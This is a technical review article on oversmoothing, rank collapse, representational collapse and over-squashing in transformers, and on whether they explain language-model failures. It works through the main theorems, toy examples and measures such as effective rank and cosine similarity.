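# Do Oversmoothing and Rank Collapse in Transformers Explain Model Failures?

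## What it means for tokens to become alike, and what would count as an explanation

Oversmoothing is the tendency of a neural network's internal representations to grow more alike from one layer to the next. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, each representation belongs to a token, which is a word or word fragment in the text. In the limiting case, called rank collapse, all tokens would have the same vector, or at least vectors pointing in the same direction, and nothing in the network would distinguish one word from another. Some researchers think that oversmoothing, or the attention patterns that counter it, explains why language models invent facts, lose track of long documents and reason unreliably. Judging that claim requires knowing something about how a transformer works and being careful with terms that the literature often uses loosely.

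### Inside a decoder transformer

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) states that GPT, Gemini and Claude all use the "decoder-only" design, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Outsiders cannot inspect the internal vectors of closed models, so nearly all the direct evidence comes from models with public weights.

A decoder holds one vector for each token at each layer, the token representation. Every layer adds two things to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the update for token *i* at layer *ℓ* is

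$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* comes from attention and *f* from a feed-forward network. The first term on the right is the old representation, carried over unchanged. Engineers call this a skip connection (or residual connection), and it matters a great deal for what follows.

Attention moves information between tokens. From each representation the layer computes a query, a key and a value, using three learned matrices. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* together give a score $s_{ij}$, and a function named softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

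$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad a_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the representation of token $j$ after normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention matrix. They are positive and each row sums to 1, so attention takes a weighted average. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what a token passes on, and the output matrix $W_O$ determines how that enters the receiving token's representation. Real layers run many of these operations, called heads, in parallel and combine them through $W_O$. The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

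The feed-forward network processes each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so only attention mixes information between tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies only the last token's representation by one more matrix to score every possible next token (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). The prompt, however long, can therefore affect the next token only through that one vector.

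### Why averaging makes tokens alike

Suppose three tokens are represented by the single numbers 1, 5 and 9. Each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, and we ignore the rest of the transformer. After one layer the numbers are 1, 3 and 5. After two they are 1, 2 and 3, and after three they are 1, 1.5 and 2. The gap between the first and last numbers halves with each layer. The later numbers move towards the first, which stays the same because the mask lets the first token attend only to itself.

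If we restore the skip connection by adding the old numbers to the averages, then divide by two as a crude stand-in for normalisation, the sequence goes from 1, 4, 7 to 1, 3.25, 5.5. The gap now shrinks by a quarter per layer instead of a half. The value and output matrices multiply the averages by learned numbers, so they may stretch differences as well as shrink them. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that the outcome depends on the eigenvalues of these weights, roughly the factors by which they stretch vectors along particular directions. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that attention on its own collapses extremely fast, so their theorem does not settle what a complete transformer will do.

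The term "oversmoothing" comes from research on graph neural networks. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied networks that operate on graphs, such as papers linked by citations, where each node repeatedly averages its features with those of its neighbours. On a citation network with 20 labelled papers per class, averaging raised the accuracy of a one-layer network from 53% to 71%, and that of a two-layer network from 56% to 80%. But on a small social network of 34 people in two camps, untrained networks separated the camps fairly well after two rounds of averaging and blurred them again after more. Li and colleagues proved that endless averaging leaves each connected part of a graph with only one pattern, which carries no trace of what distinguished its nodes. The prefix "over" is needed because some smoothing is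 the reason the method works.

The same description applies to a transformer if we treat tokens as nodes and attention weights as links. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) develops this parallel at length, and much of the vocabulary is now used for transformers too.

### Four problems that get confused

| Problem | What becomes alike or gets lost | What makes it worse |
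|---|---|---|
| Oversmoothing, in the limit rank collapse | Differences between the tokens of one prompt | More layers |
| Representational collapse | The difference between two prompts, as seen in their last tokens | Longer prompts |
| Over-squashing | The influence of a particular input token on the output | Many signals passing through few paths |
| Entropy collapse | The spread of attention, as nearly all weight lands on a few tokens | Very large attention scores |

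The first two differ in what they compare. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a prompt with a copy that repeats the last token. They proved that the two final representations become arbitrarily close as the prompt grows, if information about position fades with distance. Computers store these representations with limited precision, so at some length the remaining difference rounds away and the model has to give both prompts the same answer. This does not require many layers or a prompt whose tokens all look alike.

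Over-squashing concerns how sensitive the last token's final representation is to an input token. Barbero and colleagues measure this by the derivative of that representation with respect to the input token. If the derivative is near zero, a small change to the input token barely changes the representation. Their upper bound on the derivative adds up every route from the input token to the last one, weighting each route by the attention along it. Because it is an upper bound, it can show that an influence must be small but not that it is large. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, uses "over-squashing" and "representation collapse" as names for the same thing, whereas Arroyo and colleagues state them as separate theorems. It is better to keep them separate, because over-squashing is measured by a derivative within a single prompt and representation collapse by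 a distance between two prompts.

Entropy collapse is in one respect the opposite of rank collapse. The entropy of a row of the attention matrix, $-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$, is high when a token spreads its attention widely and near zero when it attends to a single token. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, found that very low entropy accompanies unstable training. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, relate both problems to the scale of the query and key weights in networks with random starting weights. When these weights are small, attention is nearly uniform and tokens become alike. Above a critical scale, attention concentrates on a few arbitrary tokens. A change that fixes one problem can therefore cause the other.

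Low entropy alone does not determine the attention matrix's rank, though. Entropy is zero both when every token attends only to itself, which gives the matrix full rank, and when every token attends only to the first token, which gives it rank one. Zhai and colleagues describe entropy collapse as a high-rank state, which fits the first pattern. The second is the extreme form of an attention sink, a token that draws much of the attention while carrying little meaning.

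### Three failures

Confabulation, which most papers call hallucination, is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. For example, a model asked who translated an obscure novel might give a plausible but wrong name. Studies define hallucination differently. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, counts any refusal to answer as a hallucination, including an honest "I don't know."

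Loss of context use means that the answer does not reflect needed information that is in the prompt. For example, a contract sets a notice period of 45 days on page 20, but when asked about it, the model answers 30 because 30 is common.

A model's reasoning is brittle when an irrelevant change to a problem changes its answer. For example, a model might work out a train's arrival time correctly, then get it wrong when the problem also mentions the colour of the carriages.

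It is hard to fit a single explanation to these invented cases. The question about the translator may be only ten words long, so a theory about long prompts can explain little there. Oversmoothing with depth could be the cause, but the model may also never have learned the fact. Over-squashing fits the contract case much better. Brittle reasoning is harder to explain by representational collapse, which predicts that different prompts get the same answer, because in the train problem two equivalent prompts get different answers. Arroyo and colleagues argue that too much mixing also makes a model more sensitive to small disturbances, which could explain this. But a family of theories that allows for both too little sensitivity and too much can accommodate almost any error after the fact. Anyone who invokes them should name the mechanism and the direction of the effect before looking at the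 results.

### Four tests for a collapse explanation

For years, oversmoothing was the standard explanation for why deep graph networks perform badly. In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) removed operations from 128-layer networks one at a time. Without the averaging step, the representations collapsed about as fast as before. The learned weights and the activation function were shrinking everything towards zero, a familiar problem that leaves deep networks with too little training signal. With skip connections and normalisation, Park and colleagues could train graph networks of up to 1,024 layers. Their main experiment set the starting weights in a way known to suit these networks poorly, so the size of the effect is open to argument. Transformers already have skip connections and normalisation, so the diagnosis does not automatically apply to them, but the mistake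 of treating collapse as the cause of failure because the two occur together does carry over.

A collapse explanation of a language model's failures should pass four tests.

1. The state occurs in trained models that otherwise work.
2. Within one model, it differs between inputs that lead to failure and inputs that lead to success.
3. A measure of it predicts failure better than simple baselines such as answer length or token probability.
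4. Changing it, and as little else as possible, changes the failure rate.

Passing the first establishes that collapse happens. The second and third make it a useful warning sign, and only the fourth bears on cause.

Much of the theory does not address even the first test, because it describes networks before training. In Giorlandino and Goldt's experiments, networks that start out collapsed fail to train at all, so a model good enough to release has presumably avoided the most severe collapse. Measurements on trained models disagree, so each model has to be checked separately. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (2022) reports an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between tokens in the last layer of ALBERT and RoBERTa, where 1 means identical direction. Both are older encoders, which read text in both directions. *A Study on Transformer Configuration and Training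 Objective* (2022) compared CLIP, which learns to match whole images with captions, and OPT, which learns to predict the next token, and found strong oversmoothing only in CLIP. Dovonon and colleagues likewise found that rising similarity is not inevitable in existing pretrained models.

High similarity can be harmless, and if it is present on every input, including those the model gets right, it cannot by itself explain the wrong answers. The second test therefore requires a contrast. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, 2025) gives a counterexample from graphs in which all nodes of one class collapse to one point and all nodes of the other class collapse to a different point. A standard measure registers collapse, yet the classes have become trivial to tell apart. The paper also cites graph networks that lose accuracy with depth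 whether or not their representations collapse.

The third test is harder to pass than it sounds, because wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. In 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. On another dataset, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 0.27 in the shortest fifth of one model's answers and 0.85 in the longest fifth. Length can easily affect a measure of collapse. Effective rank, for example, measures how many directions a set of vectors uses. Ten vectors can use at most ten directions, so a longer answer can have a higher effective rank whether or not it is true.

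*The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple scores based on answer length often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. It measures detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random failure above a random success, where guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three question sets, effective rank, a spectral measure, reached 0.678, while perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own tokens were, reached 0.784. On Mistral-7B, effective rank did better than perplexity, at 0.697 against 0.645. The scores also depend on how answers are graded. On one question set, effective rank scored 0.925 for Mistral when correctness was decided by word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.678 when a language model judged the meaning. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to distrust figures like the 0.925. When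 detector and grader share a bias towards length, AUROC shifts systematically, and more data will not remove the error.

One remedy is to compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that uses a model's internal states, and found an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every quarter of the length range. In the longest tenth, which had only 31 cases, it fell to 0.865. If a spectral measure stayed accurate under the same test, there would be much better reason to think it detects something other than length.

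Graph research again provides a template for the fourth test. *Evaluating Deep Graph Neural Networks* (2021) doubled the number of averaging steps without changing the number of learned layers. Accuracy stayed about the same until the averaging steps exceeded 16, whereas adding learned layers made it drop sharply. In transformers, the obvious thing to adjust is the temperature, which divides the attention scores before softmax. Zhai and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.1 while training an image model. Early in training, the cut made attention entropy fall almost to zero and training become unstable. Later in training, it did damage from which the model largely recovered. This is decent evidence about what destabilises training, but not yet about why a finished model gives wrong answers. Testing a finished model also requires a control, because a tenfold change in attention scores disrupts everything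 the heads do. Errors would have to rise more than they do after an equally large change that leaves the similarity between tokens unchanged.

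## What the collapse theorems predict for a real transformer

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved the best-known theorem about collapse in *Attention is not all you need*, for networks that consist only of attention layers. Adding skip connections, feed-forward networks, normalisation or a causal mask changes the prediction, in some cases enough to reverse it.

### Attention on its own

Stack the token representations as the rows of a matrix $X$. Dong and colleagues measure how far the tokens are from being identical with the residual,

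$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the single vector closest to all the tokens and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that copies it into every row. If "closest" refers to ordinary Euclidean distance, $\bar{x}$ is the mean token. The residual is then whatever remains of each token after we subtract the mean, and it is zero when all tokens are the same.

For a network of $L$ attention layers with $H$ heads each, they proved that

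$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{L})\rVert \;\le\; c^{\,(3^{L}-1)/2}\;\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{0})\rVert^{\,3^{L}}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\beta$ caps the size of the weights in any head, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If we multiply both sides by $\sqrt{c}$, the bound limits $\sqrt{c}$ times the final residual to the $3^L$-th power of $\sqrt{c}$ times the initial one. If that starting number is 0.5, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. This rate is called "doubly exponential" because the exponent itself grows exponentially with depth. If the starting number is above 1, the limit grows with depth and is useless. Dong and colleagues still saw collapse in experiments well outside the range where the bound guarantees it.

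The power of three comes from a feedback loop in which more similar tokens get more similar attention weights, which make the tokens more similar still. Tokens can differ after a layer only if their attention weights differ, because identical weights would give them all the same average. Adding the same amount to a token's whole row of scores doesn't change the softmax, and once we discard such terms, the only part of the scores that varies from one token's row to another's is a product of two residuals. If the differences between tokens halve, the differences in their attention weights therefore fall to about a quarter. The layer then applies those weights to tokens that are half as different, so the differences in its output fall to about an eighth.

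Dong and colleagues tested this on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019. They ran 32 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through each network, before and after training, and measured the residual at each layer relative to the size of the whole representation. When they removed the skip connections, every network collapsed rapidly.

Putting the feed-forward networks back did not seem to slow the collapse, although in theory it can. A feed-forward network multiplies $c$ by the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference between inputs, so a network with a large factor slows the collapse but also amplifies small changes to the input. Dong and colleagues caution that the experiment does not accurately represent trained transformers, because a trained feed-forward network has adapted to inputs that include the skip connection's contribution, and removing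 it makes the inputs very different from those in training. They expected a retrained network to collapse more slowly.

A smaller experiment avoids that problem because the network learned its task without skip connections. Dong and colleagues trained a single layer to predict the next point on each of two circular arcs, then ran it repeatedly on its own output. With neither a skip connection nor a feed-forward network, the two predicted paths converged to one point, even though the layer had learned each step almost perfectly. Widening the layer from 32 to 128 made this convergence hardly visible, which fits the bound because the wider layer started with a larger $\beta$.

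### Two tokens

An example with two tokens, each holding one number, shows what a skip connection changes. The tokens start at 2 and 0, and each gives itself a weight of 0.75 and the other a weight of 0.25. Attention alone turns the 2 into 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5, and the 0 into 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.5. The mean is still 1, but the difference has halved from 2 to 1. Another layer with the same weights would halve it again.

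A skip connection then adds the old values back, so the tokens become 3.5 and 0.5. Their difference has grown from 2 to 3, but their mean has doubled from 1 to 2. Relative to the mean, the difference has shrunk from 2 to 1.5, a factor of 0.75. The relative difference is what matters, because normalisation rescales the vectors anyway.

If the layer keeps the skip connection but has a value weight of −0.5, each token subtracts half of its attention average. The tokens become 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Their difference falls from 2 to 1.5, but their mean falls from 1 to 0.5, so the relative difference rises from 2 to 3. With the same attention weights as before, this layer makes the tokens less alike relative to their mean.

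With fixed attention weights, every layer multiplies the relative difference by the same factor, so the difference shrinks geometrically. Ten layers of attention alone would shrink it about a thousandfold, which is fast but much slower than doubly exponential decay.

The faster rate requires attention weights that depend on the tokens. If two tokens are at $r$ and $-r$, and the score between any two tokens is the product of their values, a layer of attention moves them to $r\tanh(r^2)$ and its negative, which is close to $r^3$ once $r$ is small. Starting from 1, $r$ falls slowly over the first two layers, to 0.76 and 0.40, and then much faster, to 0.063, 0.00024 and about $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$.

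### What skip connections preserve

Dong and colleagues explained the effect of skip connections by counting routes through the network. At each layer a signal can either pass through a head or bypass the layer, and one route bypasses every layer and delivers the input unchanged. They used this to prove that infinitely many weight settings keep the residual from shrinking at any depth. Their simplest example sets all the value weights to zero, so that attention contributes nothing. Collapse is therefore avoidable, but the proof does not show whether a particular trained model avoids it. They left a tight lower bound on the residual as an open problem.

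They also tested the routes through small trained transformers separately. Routes through one attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8 on a memorisation task, 0.6 on sorting letters and 0.65 on finding the outer points of a cloud. Long routes did little better than guessing. If long routes lose their information even in networks that have learned their tasks, a model can work despite collapse along some routes.

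In networks with random starting weights, skip connections give more limited protection. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, assumed that every token attends equally to all tokens. Each attention layer then adds the same vector to every token, which preserves the differences between tokens. But the part they share keeps growing, so the tokens point in increasingly similar directions. They proved that the average correlation between tokens, which is close to their cosine similarity, tends to 1 as the number of layers $L$ goes to infinity. Scaling what each layer adds in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$ prevents this.

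Their formulas also imply that, in a long prompt whose tokens start with a correlation of 0.1, the correlation reaches about 0.88 after 6 layers and 0.998 after 12. With the scaling, it stays near 0.23 at any depth. These figures come from a model without normalisation and with a linear function in place of the usual activation, so they are not forecasts for a trained network. Noci and colleagues observed that normalising before each layer, as most deep transformers do, seems to slow the rise.

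High similarity between tokens at the start of training prevents attention from learning. If all the tokens in a layer are identical, it makes no difference which ones a head attends to. Changing the query and key weights then has no effect on the output, and Noci and colleagues proved that the gradients of these weights are zero. When tokens are similar but not identical, the expected squared gradient of the query weights is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between tokens. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 1% of its value for uncorrelated tokens. In experiments on German-to-English translation, deeper networks started with more similar tokens and had more difficulty escaping that state.

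The assumption that attention is spread evenly across tokens is strong, and it fails when the starting weights are large enough to cause entropy collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt dropped this assumption, and their calculation also gives a way to choose starting weights that avoid both rank collapse and entropy collapse. All of these results concern untrained networks.

### The sign of the weights

In the two-token example, changing one weight from 1 to −0.5 reversed the outcome. Dovonon and colleagues worked out the general rule for a network that has skip connections and uses the same attention matrix and the same value and output weights at every layer. Let $\lambda_A$ be an eigenvalue of the attention matrix and $\lambda_H$ an eigenvalue of the combined value and output weights. Each layer multiplies the corresponding component of the token matrix by

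$$1 + \lambda_H \lambda_A$$

The attention matrix always has an eigenvalue of 1, which belongs to the component in which all tokens are equal. In the example, its other eigenvalue is 0.5 and belongs to the difference between the tokens. With a value weight of 1, the two factors are 2 and 1.5, and their ratio is the 0.75 we found above. With a value weight of −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.75, which gives the ratio of 1.5.

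Dovonon and colleagues proved that if all the eigenvalues of the combined weights are positive, the component in which tokens are equal comes to dominate. If they all lie between −1 and 0, a different component dominates and the tokens do not converge. The rank still generally falls to one, because a single component outgrows the rest, but the tokens become different multiples of one vector, possibly with opposite signs. A falling rank therefore does not have to mean that tokens are becoming the same.

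Real weights differ between layers, and their eigenvalues need not all have the same sign. The rule also omits normalisation and feed-forward networks, and its proof assumes that every attention weight is positive, which is not true with a causal mask. Dovonon and colleagues tested the rule by training models with eigenvalues restricted to one range or the other. A small image model trained on the CIFAR-100 dataset behaved as predicted on all three of their measures of smoothing, but on the larger ImageNet dataset the restriction had little effect on two of the three. They also found that negative normalisation weights can reverse the expected effect. The eigenvalues clearly matter, but we still need to measure the tokens to know how they behave.

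### Causal masks and normalisation

Dong and colleagues' feedback argument works only if every token can attend to every other. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth can attend to ten tokens, so their attention weights remain different no matter how similar the tokens become. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach and proves that attention without skip connections still collapses under a causal mask, though at an exponential rather than a doubly exponential rate. This collapse requires only one token that all the others can attend to, directly or through intermediaries, and under a causal mask the first token meets that condition.

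If $\epsilon$ is the smallest attention weight that any token gives to a token it can see, their bound on the residual after $t$ layers is

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{t})\rVert \le C(1-\epsilon)^{t}$$

for some constant $C$. For a real model this is a weak guarantee. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the last token's weights sum to 1, so the smallest of them is at most 0.001. The bound then shrinks by no more than 0.1% per layer, or about 10% over 100 layers. Actual collapse can be far quicker than an upper bound requires, but the theorem does not establish that it happens within the depth of any existing model. Restricting attention to nearby tokens weakens the guarantee further, since the first token's influence then needs many layers to reach the end of the prompt.

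Wu and colleagues also corrected the claim by Dong and colleagues that normalisation plays no role in collapse because the layer's weights can absorb it. The weights could absorb it if it rescaled each feature across all tokens, as Dong and colleagues assumed, but it rescales each token separately.

Once we treat normalisation correctly, the outcome depends on the value matrices. If they only rotate or reflect vectors, the tokens still converge exponentially under mild conditions on their starting positions. For other value matrices, Wu and colleagues constructed networks in which many inputs never collapse to rank one. In these networks, part of a token's update cancels the pull of the first token, and normalisation keeps the cancellation at the right scale from layer to layer. This proves that normalisation can prevent collapse, but it may not do so often, because their simulations suggest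 that rather few starting points lead to such arrangements.

Their experiments on BERT support the same conclusion. With random weights and attention alone, the residual went to zero under every mask they tried. Adding only normalisation kept it well above zero. With BERT's trained weights, normalisation helped only in combination with the other components.

### Full rank does not rule out severe smoothing

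A different kind of theorem concerns rank, the number of independent directions the tokens span. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that skip connections "generically" prevent rank collapse. The theorem states that for almost every input whose rank is below the maximum, adding the output of attention to the input raises its rank. In a test on BERT, the rank stayed at about 63.7 through all 12 layers with skip connections, but fell from 64 to 1 by layer 6 without them.

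The experiment is more persuasive than the theorem. "Almost every" means all except a set with zero volume, and the inputs with less than full rank already have zero volume among all possible inputs, so the statement excludes nothing. It does not hold in the most important case, when all tokens are identical. Attention and the feed-forward network then each give every token the same output, so the tokens remain identical in every later layer, even with skip connections, which can prevent complete collapse but not reverse it.

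The strength of the skip connections also matters. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes small transformers that collapsed when the experimenters weakened these connections far enough, and reports that no loss term applied to the representations reversed the collapse.

A more practical objection is that exact rank is a poor measure of smoothing. Suppose each of 64 tokens is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a private vector of length 1, and all these vectors are orthogonal. No token is a combination of the others, so the rank is 64, the maximum. But the cosine similarity between any two tokens is 100/101, or about 0.99. Noci and colleagues' calculation leads to this kind of state, in which the shared part grows while the private parts survive.

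Wu and colleagues found the same combination in trained models when they ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. All four largely preserved the full rank of their tokens, while the average cosine similarity between tokens rose with depth. Measuring rank alone would miss this rise, but the rise does not necessarily mean that most of the information is gone. In the 64-token example, the tokens are very alike, yet a later layer whose weights ignore the shared vector could still recover every private vector.

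### When more even attention makes tokens more alike

So far, no result has covered a causal attention layer with a skip connection, normalisation and trained weights all together. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, analyse such a layer for a single step. They ask what happens to token similarity if we keep the tokens and weights fixed and gradually make attention more even:

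$$Y(\lambda) = \beta Z + WZ\big[(1-\lambda)I + \lambda A_u\big]^\top$$

The columns of $Z$ are the normalised tokens, $\beta$ is the strength of the skip connection, and $W$ combines the head's value and output weights. The attention pattern is $I$ at $\lambda = 0$, where each token attends only to itself, and $A_u$ at $\lambda = 1$, where each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens.

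The answer depends on what $W$ does to the difference between two tokens. Write $\Delta$ for that difference and average over pairs of tokens:

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^\top W \Delta\big], \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert W\Delta\rVert^2\big]$$

Theorem 5.1 of the paper then gives two conditions:

- If $\beta a > 0$, similarity rises steadily as attention becomes more even.
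- If $\beta a + b < 0$, similarity falls steadily as attention becomes more even.

$a$ is positive when $W$ turns a difference between tokens into an output that points in roughly the same direction as that difference. A token that attends to itself then reinforces its distinctive features, and spreading its attention dilutes this effect. When $a$ is sufficiently negative, a token that attends to itself cancels its distinctive features, and spreading its attention weakens the cancellation. If $a$ is only slightly negative, neither condition holds and the theorem is inconclusive. Without a skip connection, $\beta$ is zero and similarity can never fall steadily, because $b$ cannot be negative.

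The two-token example shows both effects, although each of its tokens can attend to the other. The relative difference starts at 2, and the table gives its value after one layer with a skip connection.

| Weight on itself / on the other token | Value weight 1 | Value weight −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

Súkeník and colleagues examined LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B to find out which column resembles real models. The theorem relies on an approximation to average cosine similarity that closely matched the measured values, even for most individual heads. About half the heads met the condition under which similarity must rise, and few met the one under which it must fall. Measured directly, similarity increased in most heads as attention became more even.

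In LLaMA3-8B, the value and output weights made tokens less alike, and attention made them more alike again. The effect of attention was slightly stronger on average. Replacing the model's attention weights with uniform ones made tokens considerably more alike.

This is the best evidence that the smoothing tendency exists in trained models, not just simplified ones. However, Súkeník and colleagues assessed heads one at a time and scaled each head's output up to the size of the token representations, to stand in for the many heads that add up within a layer. The size of the rise depends on that choice. Their analysis also stops before the feed-forward network, which may separate the tokens again, and they leave open how the effect builds up over many layers.

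A released model's weights are fixed, but how evenly it spreads its attention depends partly on the length of the prompt. In *Mind the gap* (2024), Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner studied how tokens collapse within a single attention layer as the prompt grows. Cirrincione summarises the cause as a gap between the two largest singular values of the attention matrix, which are factors by which the matrix stretches vectors. In the two-token example, these values are 1 for the mean and 0.5 for the difference. The wider the gap, the less of the difference the matrix preserves.

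Súkeník and colleagues note that the proof covers only a single head at initialisation, without skip connections, normalisation or feed-forward networks. A trained head can resist collapse by sharpening its scores or by placing its weight on an attention sink. Collapse with length is distinct from representational collapse, which is defined by the similarity between the representations of two prompts rather than between the tokens of one prompt.

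### Predictions for a deployed model

For a model with ordinary skip connections and a few dozen layers, the theory gives no reason to expect complete collapse. Full rank is the normal finding, so it isn't evidence that a model is free of problems. Similarity between tokens may rise through some layers and fall through others, depending on the model's weights. The firmest prediction is that if something makes trained heads spread their attention more evenly, the tokens that leave those heads should on average be more alike, unless the feed-forward networks undo the effect.

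Applying this to individual mistakes is harder. Only the tokens and the attention patterns differ between a question a model answers correctly and one it gets wrong. None of the theorems predicts which questions will produce more smoothing, and none involves whether an answer is true.

The theorems also don't establish how much similarity is too much. Lee argues that mixing becomes a problem only once tokens have lost too much of the information that distinguishes them, and that limit depends on what information the later layers need. A cosine similarity of 0.99 might ruin one computation and leave another unharmed. Determining its effect requires measuring the trained model layer by layer.

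## How to measure collapse in a trained model

Every measure in this section starts from a matrix $X$ whose $n$ rows are the token representations of one prompt at one layer. Some papers apply the same formulas to other matrices. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), for example, stacks the last-token representations of many prompts. That matrix shows how well a model separates prompts, which has more to do with representational collapse than with oversmoothing. Two papers can therefore report different quantities as the "effective rank" of the same layer of the same model. Measures of the attention matrix, such as the Fiedler value, describe how tokens mix rather than the representations that result.

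### Five measures

The simplest measure compares the residual from the previous section with the size of the whole matrix:

$$r(X) = \frac{\lVert X - \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top\rVert_F}{\lVert X\rVert_F}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean token, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The ratio $r$ is 0 when all tokens are identical and close to 1 when they have little in common. Long vectors affect the ratio more than short ones, which can hide a collapse. For example, if 99 tokens of length 10 are identical and one more token, perpendicular to them, has length 1,000, then $r$ is 0.99.

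Average pairwise cosine similarity ignores length:

$$\rho(X) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

In the same example $\rho$ is 0.98, which correctly indicates that the tokens point in nearly the same direction. But $\rho$ can miss collapse when tokens point in opposite directions, because positive and negative cosines cancel. If 50 tokens point one way along a line and 50 point the other way, $\rho$ is about −0.01, even though all the tokens lie on that line. The negative eigenvalues described in the previous section can produce a state like this.

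If we first rescale every token to length 1, the two measures carry the same information, because $\rho = 1 - \frac{n}{n-1}r^2$. Reporting both on normalised tokens therefore gives no more evidence than reporting one. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about cosine similarity and total variance.

The other three measures use the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of $X$. Call the sum of the tokens' squared lengths their energy. The squared singular values show how this energy divides among perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that holds the most. Effective rank and matrix-based entropy are

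$$\mathrm{erank}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

$$H(X) = -\sum_k q_k\log q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The fifth measure is $q_1$, the first direction's share of the energy, which many papers call anisotropy.

Effective rank ranges from 1, when all tokens lie along one direction, to the number of tokens or dimensions, whichever is smaller. It never exceeds the ordinary rank, and multiplying the whole matrix by a constant or reordering its rows doesn't change it, as *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) notes. Dovonon and colleagues prefer it to ordinary rank because ordinary rank depends heavily on the threshold below which a singular value counts as zero. Entropy is zero when one direction holds all the energy. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and its maximum for $n$ tokens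 is $\log n$ if the vectors have at least $n$ dimensions.

### One long token can look like collapse

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, all perpendicular to one another. The first has length 1,000 and the rest have length 10. The first token contributes 1,000,000 to the energy and the other 99 contribute 9,900 between them, so the first direction holds 99.0%. The entropy is 0.10 nats out of a possible 4.61, which looks like almost total collapse. If we delete the first token, the entropy is 4.60, the maximum for 99 tokens, so the other tokens have not collapsed.

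The table compares this prompt with the previous section's 64 tokens, each made of a large shared vector and a small private one.

| Measure | 100 perpendicular tokens, one very long | The same without the long token | 64 tokens with a large shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance from the mean | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.099 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Effective rank | 19.7 of 100 | 99 of 99 | 12.3 of 64 |
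| Entropy (nats) | 0.10 of 4.61 | 4.60 of 4.60 | 0.10 of 4.16 |
| Share of the first direction | 99.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

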